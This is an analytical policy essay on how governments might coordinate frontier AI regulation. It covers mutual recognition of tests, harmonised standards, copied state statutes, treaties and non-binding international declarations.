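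Oversight is harder for AI than for most products because developers change their models often. A recognised test result would have to specify the version tested, and governments would have to agree which updates require a new test. The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on an earlier approval, since Boeing had presented it as an update to a design that regulators already knew.

A government can easily reverse its acceptance of a foreign approval if the model runs on its developer's servers. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Nicolaidis and Shaffer saw a similar problem in satellite television, where a government that changed its mind could not easily stop its citizens from watching foreign channels.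 Governments should therefore be most cautious about relying on foreign tests when a developer plans to release the weights.

American states may also need the consent of Congress to make such promises. The US Constitution requires it for a state's agreements with foreign powers, though courts do not apply the requirement to every arrangement. California and Quebec accept each other's permits for greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to their agreement. The ruling is a useful precedent for an arrangement between California and the AI Office, but a court might be less willing to uphold an agreement on a subject so close to national security.

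### Article 39 of the AI Act

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body established in a non-EU country can do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. As of early December 2026, the EU appears to have concluded none for AI, and its 1998 mutual recognition agreement with the United States has no section on AI.

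Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models. Notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and the software in some medical devices, but the AI Office instead supervises the providers of general-purpose models directly. If a company built a diagnostic tool on the San Francisco developer's model, an American body might one day certify the tool for the European market, but the certificate would not show that the developer had met its own duties under Articles 53 and 55.

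An American evaluator can already contribute less formally, because the Code's safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators and does not require them to be European. A developer could give an evaluator's results to the AI Office and describe that evaluator's role in the transparency report that California requires. Each authority would still judge for itself what the results show.

### Whether other governments could rely on Illinois audits

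Other governments could in principle also use the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that newly becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the duty starts. Developers have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send the report to two state authorities.

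Any government can read the published copy of an Illinois audit report, but none has promised to accept it in place of its own checks. Because the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois act, a clean report would give California's attorney general little evidence of compliance with duties that exist only in California. It would provide no evidence about the EU's wider list of risks.

An audit report that finds violations would be more useful to other jurisdictions than one that finds none. A developer will probably publish one framework for California, New York and Illinois, so if an Illinois auditor found that the company had broken it, the company would likely have violated the law in the other two states too. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". Companies may respond by negotiating the wording or redacting heavily, which would make the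 reports less useful to everyone.

A better arrangement would copy the telecommunications model and let one auditor check the company against several laws in a single visit, without requiring any state to give up its own rules. Supervision of the auditors is still missing. In the 1998 agreement each side named authorities that had to audit its laboratories, whereas the Illinois developer chooses its own auditor, subject to the statutory criteria on expertise and conflicts of interest. Other governments would want to know who removes an auditor that does poor work. Generally accepted auditing standards were also developed for company accounts, so two competent auditors could test the same safety framework very differently.

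### Testing by government AI institutes

In November 2024, government institutes that test advanced AI formed an international network with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Later exercises compared how models behaved in different languages and examined how to test AI agents. The organisers of the agent exercise were more interested in the testing methods than in the scores.

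No member has committed to accepting another's results in place of its own. Most of the institutes cannot approve or ban a model, so they issue no approvals for others to recognise. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it has enforcement powers.

The American and British institutes have worked together most closely. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. One round of access served two governments, which is much of what a developer would want from mutual recognition. But the arrangement depended on the companies' consent, and neither government could have used it to stop a release.

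Developers can stop agreeing to voluntary testing. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first such decision about a major model. Britain had no frontier AI statute, so officials could not compel access. A parliamentary committee has since called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing, and OpenAI has suggested giving it a central role in any new regime.

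If Britain had agreed to rely on American tests, the US government could have shared any results it had for Mythos 5.1, but it might have refused because results on hacking or biological weapons are sensitive. A dependable arrangement would therefore need at least one government with a legal right to test and a duty to pass on the results. The 1998 agreement is a model for drafting that duty, since it obliged both sides to keep each other's commercial secrets.

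Mondaq also reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants to work with partners such as Canada and the United Kingdom on evaluating models. The AI Office could supply the legal power that Britain lacks, though the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could share.

### The weakest-regulator objection

Germany raised the best-known objection to mutual recognition in the Cassis de Dijon case. It argued that if each country had to accept the others' products, the laxest rules would apply everywhere, and in an extreme case "a single Member State could enact legislation for the whole Community". A frontier developer could similarly set up in whichever participating country had the weakest requirements. TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer groups, made a related argument about the 1998 agreement. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001)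 warned that looser oversight would help companies evade regulation, and that such agreements tie governments to existing standards and make those standards harder to improve.

The objection is strongest against accepting another country's rules. Where a foreign laboratory tests against the host country's rules, a lax government cannot lower the standard, but companies can still look for a lenient laboratory. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a notified body in Slovakia willing to approve it. Manufacturers could choose any notified body in the EU, and the bodies competed for their fees. The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017. Illinois developers will also choose and pay their auditors.

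Defenders of mutual recognition can point to the FDA, which assessed foreign inspectorates of medicine factories one at a time before accepting them. A company therefore gained nothing by moving production to a country whose inspectorate the FDA had not accepted. Governments could accept AI evaluators in the same way, and could assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose. Frontier AI developers also have less reason to move than manufacturers do, because their staff and data centres are hard to relocate and the EU's duties apply wherever a model's provider is based.

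TACD's point about frozen standards is harder to answer. The 1998 agreement let each side set whatever level of protection it wanted, but if one side's new testing requirements shut out the other's exporters, the other could suspend its obligations. That threat could discourage a government from adding a test for a newly discovered danger. An AI agreement should exempt urgent safety tests from this retaliation.

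### Whether AI tests are reliable enough to accept abroad

The other serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well enough for a foreign government to depend on the result. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts these models with aircraft autopilot software, whose behaviour engineers can predict and whose failures they can trace to code that a person wrote. Engineers cannot do either for a model that learned from data. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but passing them is weak evidence that a model will never behave dangerously, particularly since better prompting may draw out abilities that the first testers missed.

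Government capacity is also limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. It calls for joint work on evaluations that produces "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

Under this objection, regulators could not recognise another jurisdiction's verdict that a model is safe, but they could still recognise its evidence. A British evaluator could send the EU's AI Office its test questions, the model's answers and a record of how much effort went into drawing out dangerous abilities, and the AI Office could run further tests if it had doubts. This would still save work, especially on biological weapons, where few people have both the expertise and the security clearance. Some facts can be established without new science,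 such as how much computation a developer used or whether it published its framework on time.

The 737 MAX also weakens the comparison with aviation, because engineers understood that aircraft's software once they examined it. The regulators failed because they relied on one another without looking closely enough. The FDA and its European counterparts avoided this by observing audits of each other's inspectorates for several years before the revised agreement took effect. The AI institutes' joint exercises could serve the same purpose if they moved on to the models and tests that governments rely on. But because frontier developers release new models every few months, the institutes cannot take 20 years to do this.

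## Common standards, codes and copied statutes

Harmonisation brings governments' rules closer together, whereas mutual recognition lets them keep different rules and accept each other's checks. The more alike the rules are, the less governments need mutual recognition. Separate legislatures, such as California's and New York's, can harmonise their laws by enacting the same wording. Governments can also refer to a technical standard that an outside body maintains, or publish a table showing where two existing frameworks match.

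### How California's text spread

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York governors can negotiate such changes through "chapter amendments", signing a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second one that amends it. The second bill repealed the original article and substituted one that mostly follows SB 53, though the sponsor kept some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

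The swap removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and also dropped the original bill's coverage of "distilled" models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. This is a real loss of coverage, because a distilled model can have much of the larger one's ability with far less training computation. Other changes made the law broader. The original bill applied only to models whose computing costs exceeded $100 million, and it set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Californian text has no cost test and sets the harm threshold at more than 50.

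The copying also seems to have caused a mistake. The New York State Senate's text exempts summaries of internal-use risk from public records requests, but it describes them as reports made under section 1421, when the duty to send them is in section 1422. The mistake probably arose because California puts that duty in the same section as the safety framework, which New York covers in section 1421. A court would most likely apply the exemption anyway.

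Illinois borrowed from both California and New York. Its framework section has California's ten topics and the verb "approaches", while its reporting deadline and fines match New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Its best-known addition, the yearly audit, was first proposed in California. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

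GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". The bargaining in New York supports this, but nobody coordinates later amendments. If California changes its definition of an incident in 2027, the other two definitions will stay the same until someone amends them.

American states have long had this problem with the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales, bank payments and secured loans. Legal experts draft it, and each state's legislature enacts it separately. The drafters proposed amendments on emerging technologies in 2022, and MultiState lists those amendments among the laws New York enacted in 2025. Louisiana has never adopted the part on sales. The frontier AI laws have no common drafting body to propose amendments.

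Courts can reduce the drift, because American judges often presume that a legislature that copies another state's statute also meant to adopt the settled interpretation of that state's courts. But judges can depart from that interpretation, and SB 53 is so new that it has hardly any settled interpretation yet.

### What a technical standard covers

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, and companies can usually choose whether to follow it. ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, introduce controls, monitor the results and keep improving. The standard has the same layout as older ones on quality (ISO 9001)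 and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so companies can combine them. Outside auditors can certify compliance.

A certificate shows that a company has a process, but not that its models are safe. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how a company manages security, not how its products behave. They add that an AI model may respond unpredictably to prompts that nobody tried before certification. The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 42001. The San Francisco developer could have its procedures certified and still set its danger thresholds too high.

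All three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. California's version is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the requirement as a duty to show alignment with standards, which overstates it, because a developer could comply by explaining that it finds the existing standards unsuitable.

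The clause names no standard, so two developers can satisfy it with different ones. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. The clause will make frameworks more alike only if the industry settles on one standard. If every large developer promised to follow the same one, all three attorneys general could enforce that promise.

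### Why Europe's harmonised standards are late

The EU's harmonised standards, which give companies a presumption of conformity, go through a more formal process. CEN and CENELEC write them for the European Commission. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text, and national members and other interested parties comment on it during the Enquiry stage. The members then normally hold a formal vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption starts at that point and applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

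The Commission sent its first request for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union, a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, and delivery was projected for the second half of that year. The rules for high-risk AI systems, which the standards were meant to support, were due to apply that August, so companies would have had little or no time to use the standards.

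Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to complexity, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. He adds that parts of the AI Act had no counterpart in existing international work. ISO's management standards, for example, define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and rights.

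In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that they could skip the formal vote if the Enquiry went well and leave the comments they had received for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported objections, some from drafters inside the two bodies, that a smaller drafting circle would weaken consensus. The EU still postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, and the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delayed standards as one reason.

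CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard changes very little for the San Francisco developer because it supports the rules for high-risk systems, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". A customer that builds a recruitment tool on the developer's model may need EN 18286. The developer's own duties under Articles 53 and 55 still appear to have no harmonised standard, so the developer would rely on the Code of Practice.

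American legislators could give that Code legal effect too. An Illinois General Assembly bill separate from SB 315 would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as complying with certain duties if it "agrees to be bound" by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act. The same text would then help the developer comply in both the EU and Illinois. The drawback for Illinois is that people in Europe could rewrite the text, and the lines quoted here do not assign a state agency to check each new version.

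### Crosswalks and the Canadian study

A crosswalk is a table that pairs each part of one framework with the closest part of another. NIST has worked on several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including one with Singapore for Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and one with Japan for Japan's guidelines for business. The NIST framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that already follows it can use a crosswalk to see which of its documents would also be useful under the Singaporean or Japanese framework. A crosswalk does not change anyone's legal duties, and regulators do not have to accept a document because of it.

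Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, applied the same method to the binding and non-binding rules of Canada's federal government and of Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. He collected their laws, directives and policies and recorded each obligation with its trigger, the people it binds, its timetable and its means of enforcement. He sorted the resulting 127 requirements by the four NIST functions and by stage in the life of an AI system, then looked for overlaps, conflicts and gaps.

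He found 23 overlapping requirements, such as telling people that an AI system is involved and documenting how the system works. Others were complementary. For example, the federal government requires an assessment of a system's overall impact, while Quebec requires one focused on privacy. He reports only two potential conflicts, neither a true contradiction. Federal rules call for outside reviewers while Ontario emphasises internal governance, but an organisation can have both. Quebec's law covers some low-impact systems more strictly than the federal rules do, but an organisation can meet the stricter rule.

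The study is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. Etemad works for the company whose compliance framework the paper presents. He counts 47 federal requirements, but the seven areas he lists add up to 57, so the figure of 127 is approximate. Few organisations face all five sets of rules, because the federal directive binds federal institutions, Ontario's law covers the public sector and Quebec's covers private companies. British Columbia had only policies and guidance.

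He also describes a conflict that a crosswalk can easily miss. Testing a system for bias requires data about people's race, sex or age, and privacy laws restrict the collection of that data. A crosswalk pairs rules on the same subject, so the bias and privacy rules would be in different rows. Someone comparing the frontier AI laws could likewise match every reporting duty and overlook a clash between one government's publication rule and another's secrecy rule.

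### The Basel accords

Banking shows how a text with no legal force can become law in many countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, began work in the mid-1970s after the German bank Herstatt collapsed. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that internationally active banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. A $100 loan to an ordinary company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted at half its value and required $4.

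Each country then enacted the rule in its own way. American agencies issued regulations under powers from Congress, and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted directives that its members wrote into national law. A German bank with too little capital therefore broke German law, not the accord. Governments joined partly because Britain and the United States had announced a joint standard in 1987, which other countries' banks risked having to meet to operate in London and New York. Average capital at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though investors were also demanding that banks hold more.

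National versions have differed ever since. When the Committee revised the accord in 2004, the EU applied the new version to all its banks, while American regulators required it only of the largest. The revised text used credit ratings to measure risk, but in 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, so regulators had to invent a substitute. The EU reduced the capital banks needed for loans to small businesses, which the Basel text did not allow.

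The Basel Committee reviews its members' banking rules against its standards and publishes grades. In December 2014 it rated the American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU faced no penalty and its law remained valid, but the published review showed where it had departed from the standards. A committee of AI regulators could review national rules against a common definition of a reportable incident in the same way, and publish which governments had shortened the list of incidents or extended the reporting deadline.

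### The arguments for and against uniform rules

The case for giving frontier AI laws the same content has three premises:

1. Different rules on the same subject cost developers money without making their models safer.
2. Differences leave gaps, because companies can look for the most lenient government and each regulator can assume that another is watching.
3. One wording makes duties clearer to the people who owe them.

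If these are true, governments should adopt the same rules. Opponents reach the opposite conclusion from premises of their own:

1. Nobody yet knows which frontier AI rules work, and governments find out by trying different ones.
2. A mistake in a uniform rule is repeated wherever governments adopt it.
3. Uniform rules give power to people whom voters cannot remove, such as members of standards committees.

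The cost argument for harmonisation is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charitable arm funded, argue that consistent rules help new companies enter a market. But the heaviest duties in the three states begin at $500 million in revenue. Etemad, using data from 15 organisations, estimates that outside help with separate assessments costs up to $75,000 per system, or 0.015% of that revenue. His claim that a unified assessment would halve the time, from 12–16 weeks to 6–8, rests on scenarios he constructed. The shortage of expert testers is a better argument, since they should not have to repeat a test because two governments require different forms.

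Companies seem to value similar laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act and told the New York Times that similar legislation in two large states was good for policy. However, their support is weak evidence that similar laws reduce costs, because New York had agreed to a law that was milder as well as more uniform.

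Uniform rules can close gaps, but they can also spread them. If every government required incident reports, a developer could not avoid reporting by moving. However, New York and Illinois copied California's gap on stolen model weights. The EU Code's drafters avoided that gap by writing their own definition.

Of the three premises, the one about clarity is strongest for incidents, because staff working to a short deadline would have only one definition to apply. Clear wording helps less with broad duties such as reducing risk, because courts in different jurisdictions can interpret the same words differently.

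Opponents are right that different rules produce useful evidence. From 2028, Illinois will show how much audits cost, who can carry them out and what they find. But comparing states is a poor way to measure how the rules affect safety, because the same few companies fall under all three laws. If an Illinois audit makes a developer more careful, its models become safer in California too.

The Basel accords also show how a shared rule can spread a mistake. Under the 2004 text, top-rated mortgage securities counted at 20% of their value when banks calculated how much capital they needed, a figure American regulators had already adopted in 2001. A bank needed $4 of capital for $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 if those mortgages were packaged into a top-rated security. This gave banks in different countries the same incentive to buy these securities. Banks in several countries did, and many lost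 heavily at the same time when the ratings proved wrong in 2007 and 2008, though the capital rules were only one cause.

The objection about unelected bodies has some support in Europe. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about faulty building material, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. Until recently, people often had to buy a copy to read one. In 2024 the Court ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give access to standards on toy safety. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since looked into who can help write the AI standards and how open the process is. In November 2026 she called on the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

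Defenders can reply that elected legislators wrote the AI Act's requirements, that the Commission reviews each standard, and that companies may comply in other ways. These points answer the legal objection better than the practical one. Most companies will follow the standard because it is the safest way to comply, and those that can afford to send staff to the committee have more influence over it. Wasi and colleagues support common standards but warn that large companies can capture them and use them to shut out smaller competitors. They recommend open drafting and versions that change with the technology.

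### Whether SB 53 is too weak to be the national rule

Uniformity is worth less if the shared text is poor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law, for four reasons:

- **Verification:** nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
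- **Minimum standards:** a company could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk.
- **Updating:** California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct the law, but Congress may take years.
- **Emergencies:** the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it has found in a model already on sale.

The group pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a better example because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. New York then replaced those provisions with California's, which is the clearest case so far of harmonisation lowering a standard.

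Brookings partly defends SB 53 because it turns much of what leading companies already claim to do into law, which puts them on an equal footing. This matters if competition tempts a company to abandon its promises. The complaint about minimum standards remains, because a company can still rewrite its framework.

The later states have fixed parts of the template. Illinois added independent audits, which address verification, and New York's new office can write further rules, which helps keep the law up to date. A federal law that combined the two would meet half of the group's objections. But none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety or gives its officials power to act in an emergency.

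Supporters of SB 53 could also defend the lack of minimum standards because testing methods are immature, and a detailed federal standard written now might require the wrong tests for years. But that is a stronger reason to let an agency set and revise the standards, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, than to have none.

How much the weakness matters depends on whether a federal law would let states set stricter rules. If it did, a federal copy of SB 53 would add duties in the 47 states that have no similar law and take nothing away from Illinois. If it overrode state law, Illinois would lose its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline, and only Congress could restore them.

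## Treaties, joint declarations and international bodies

A legislature that copies another government's statute can later amend its copy without asking anyone. A treaty limits that freedom because each state that joins has an obligation to the others to do what it promised. Treaties are also the most likely common source of law for several legal systems, since lawyers mostly agree on what makes a treaty valid.

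### How a treaty reaches a developer

A treaty is a written agreement under international law by which states, or bodies such as the EU, intend to bind themselves. A text's name does not determine whether it is a treaty, since governments have used "convention", "protocol" and "compact" for both binding and non-binding texts.

Governments usually consent to a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signing shows that a government intends to join. Until it decides whether to ratify, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it need not carry the treaty out. Ratification binds it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to block a treaty. North Macedonia has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка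 интелигенција* reports that what ratification would involve had yet to be analysed. A treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text requires.

A treaty in force binds the state, and domestic law decides whether it also binds people inside the state. Courts in many countries apply a treaty provision without a statute if it is precise and does more than instruct governments. Lawyers call this direct effect, and American lawyers call such a provision self-executing. American and French courts apply the Montreal Convention on air travel this way because it makes "the carrier" liable. British courts need a statute to apply a treaty, however precise its wording.

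Other treaties bind only states. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid its residents to make chemical weapons, but it does not bind those residents directly, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Bond v. United States* (2014). An American chemist must instead obey the statute that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention.

The choice of wording would matter just as much to the San Francisco developer. Suppose the United States ratified a treaty under which each party must "ensure" that developers report a loss of control within 72 hours, but Congress passed no law to implement it. The United States would be in breach, but the developer would still have the 15 days that California law ordinarily allows. If the treaty instead said that developers must themselves report within 72 hours, an American court might apply that duty to the company as federal law.

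A state can break a treaty without any effect on its domestic law, even when lives depend on compliance. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. It ordered a review of their cases. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States under international law, but held 6–3 that American courts could not enforce it without a statute. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

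### Six texts and four questions

The table shows who is bound, by what act, who interprets the text and what happens after a breach. The Seoul commitments are safety promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit. The September call is a joint statement by national leaders, the Paris call is a joint text of governments and companies, and the Dumfries House Principles are ten principles that Britain's King Charles III launched with AI companies. All three date from the last four months of 2026. The Manchester Compact is a British proposal with no text yet.

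| Text | Who is bound | By what act | Who interprets it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Parties: states and the EU | Ratification, once the convention is in force | The parties, meeting as a conference, and their own courts | Talks between the parties; no fines |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody in law; 20 companies made promises | Public announcement | Each company | Bad publicity, and possibly a claim for misleading the public |
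| September call | Nobody | Endorsement by leaders | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris call | Nobody in law; seven companies made promises | Signature of a common text | Nobody named | No sanctions stated |
| Dumfries House Principles | Nobody | Publication, with voluntary support | Nobody | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided; aimed at G20 governments | Signing planned for November 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |

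The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two-year negotiation of its Framework Convention on AI, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The organisation's ministers adopted the text in May 2024. It obliges parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or address the risks through other suitable measures.

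The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature in September 2024, no signatory had done so. The European Parliament has since approved EU accession by 455 votes to 101, but the Council of the EU still has to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. It is unclear whether five signatories had ratified the convention by December 2026.

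The convention has little effect on the San Francisco developer. It sets no computing threshold and no deadline for incident reports, and the EU plans to carry it out through the AI Act, which already binds the company. The United States signed in 2024 but would have to ratify the convention before it had many obligations to the other parties. If a party broke the convention, the others could raise the matter at their conference and negotiate, but they could not take the company to any court under it.

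At Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define unacceptable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This last promise goes further than California's SB 53, which never requires a company to stop developing or deploying a model. SB 53 would make the promise enforceable if the developer wrote it into its published framework. Otherwise a prosecutor would have to argue that the company had misled the public, which a general consumer protection law might allow.

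### The September call

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It calls for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

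The call asks companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a legislature can require them to. The leaders who signed could have promised to propose such laws at home, but did not. This omission matters little for signatories in the EU, where the AI Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them.

As of 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission had joined the frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Nine more countries joined shortly afterwards. The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

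At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a more practical step. Interested countries would run a pilot to securely share reports of AI incidents, including near misses that harmed nobody, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Wong modelled the idea on aviation, where investigators study near misses. The pilot would cover more incidents than the American state laws, which require no report when thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. But governments can share only what they know, so the pilot would depend on companies voluntarily reporting incidents that the law doesn't require them to disclose.

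### The Paris call, the Dumfries House Principles and the Manchester Compact

France held its own meeting on 9 November. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a text in which developers commit to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

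The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. Companies, officials and academics drafted them in confidential discussions after a meeting with the king in September, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Under the principles, AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must stay in control. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), and Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed them. Signing would not have changed their legal effect, but it would have made abandoning them later more embarrassing. The principles leave the most dangerous subjects to governments. Absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement,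 according to the passage reported in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026).

Britain wants to supply that agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
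- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The middle two resemble existing duties in the EU or Illinois, so they would be the easiest to turn into precise treaty language. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

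Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign the compact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Any ratification would happen afterwards in each country, not at the summit as Freedom Bunker says. The G20 has no founding treaty, no court and no power to make law. It normally works by consensus, although the 2025 summit in Johannesburg adopted a declaration despite a boycott by the United States. If leaders endorse the compact as they usually endorse G20 texts, it will not be legally binding.

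### Whether many declarations weaken one another

The philosopher Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that international declarations on AI do harm by accumulating. Governments have issued them at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi since 2023, the last endorsed by 88 countries and organisations, and Floridi counts none of them as a step towards binding law. He compares them to money that a central bank prints without any growth in output, so that each new unit buys less. The warnings are true, unlike the boy's false alarms in Aesop's fable, but people stop listening because nobody ever acts on them.

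Floridi attributes the decline to three mechanisms. Audiences tire of hearing every summit called historic. Distrust of one empty text spreads to other institutions. Companies' incentives stay the same, so they attend, sign and change little. He calls the result a governance illusion, in which voters assume that somebody is in charge and politicians answer demands for legislation by pointing to the declarations. It most harms people who cannot protect themselves by other means, such as welfare claimants accused of fraud by a faulty algorithm.

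Floridi does not reject soft law, meaning norms without legal force. He separates "iterative" soft law, which prepares a binding rule, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes its place, and offers four signs for telling them apart while a text is still in draft:

1. It has a review mechanism or an expiry date.
2. It describes itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
3. It gives named actors specific responsibilities.
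4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks a text with none of the four is almost certainly substitutive. Of the texts he examines, only the OECD's AI principles come out well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, backs them with peer review.

The Dumfries House Principles have none of these signs. The September call does little better, because it assigns tasks to whole groups and asks UN members only to "explore" an institution, though it did lead to a meeting and a proposed pilot. The public directory in the Paris call would be a modest form of monitoring. The Manchester Compact already has a signing date, and it could have the other signs if Britain's draft specifies who must report what, and to whom.

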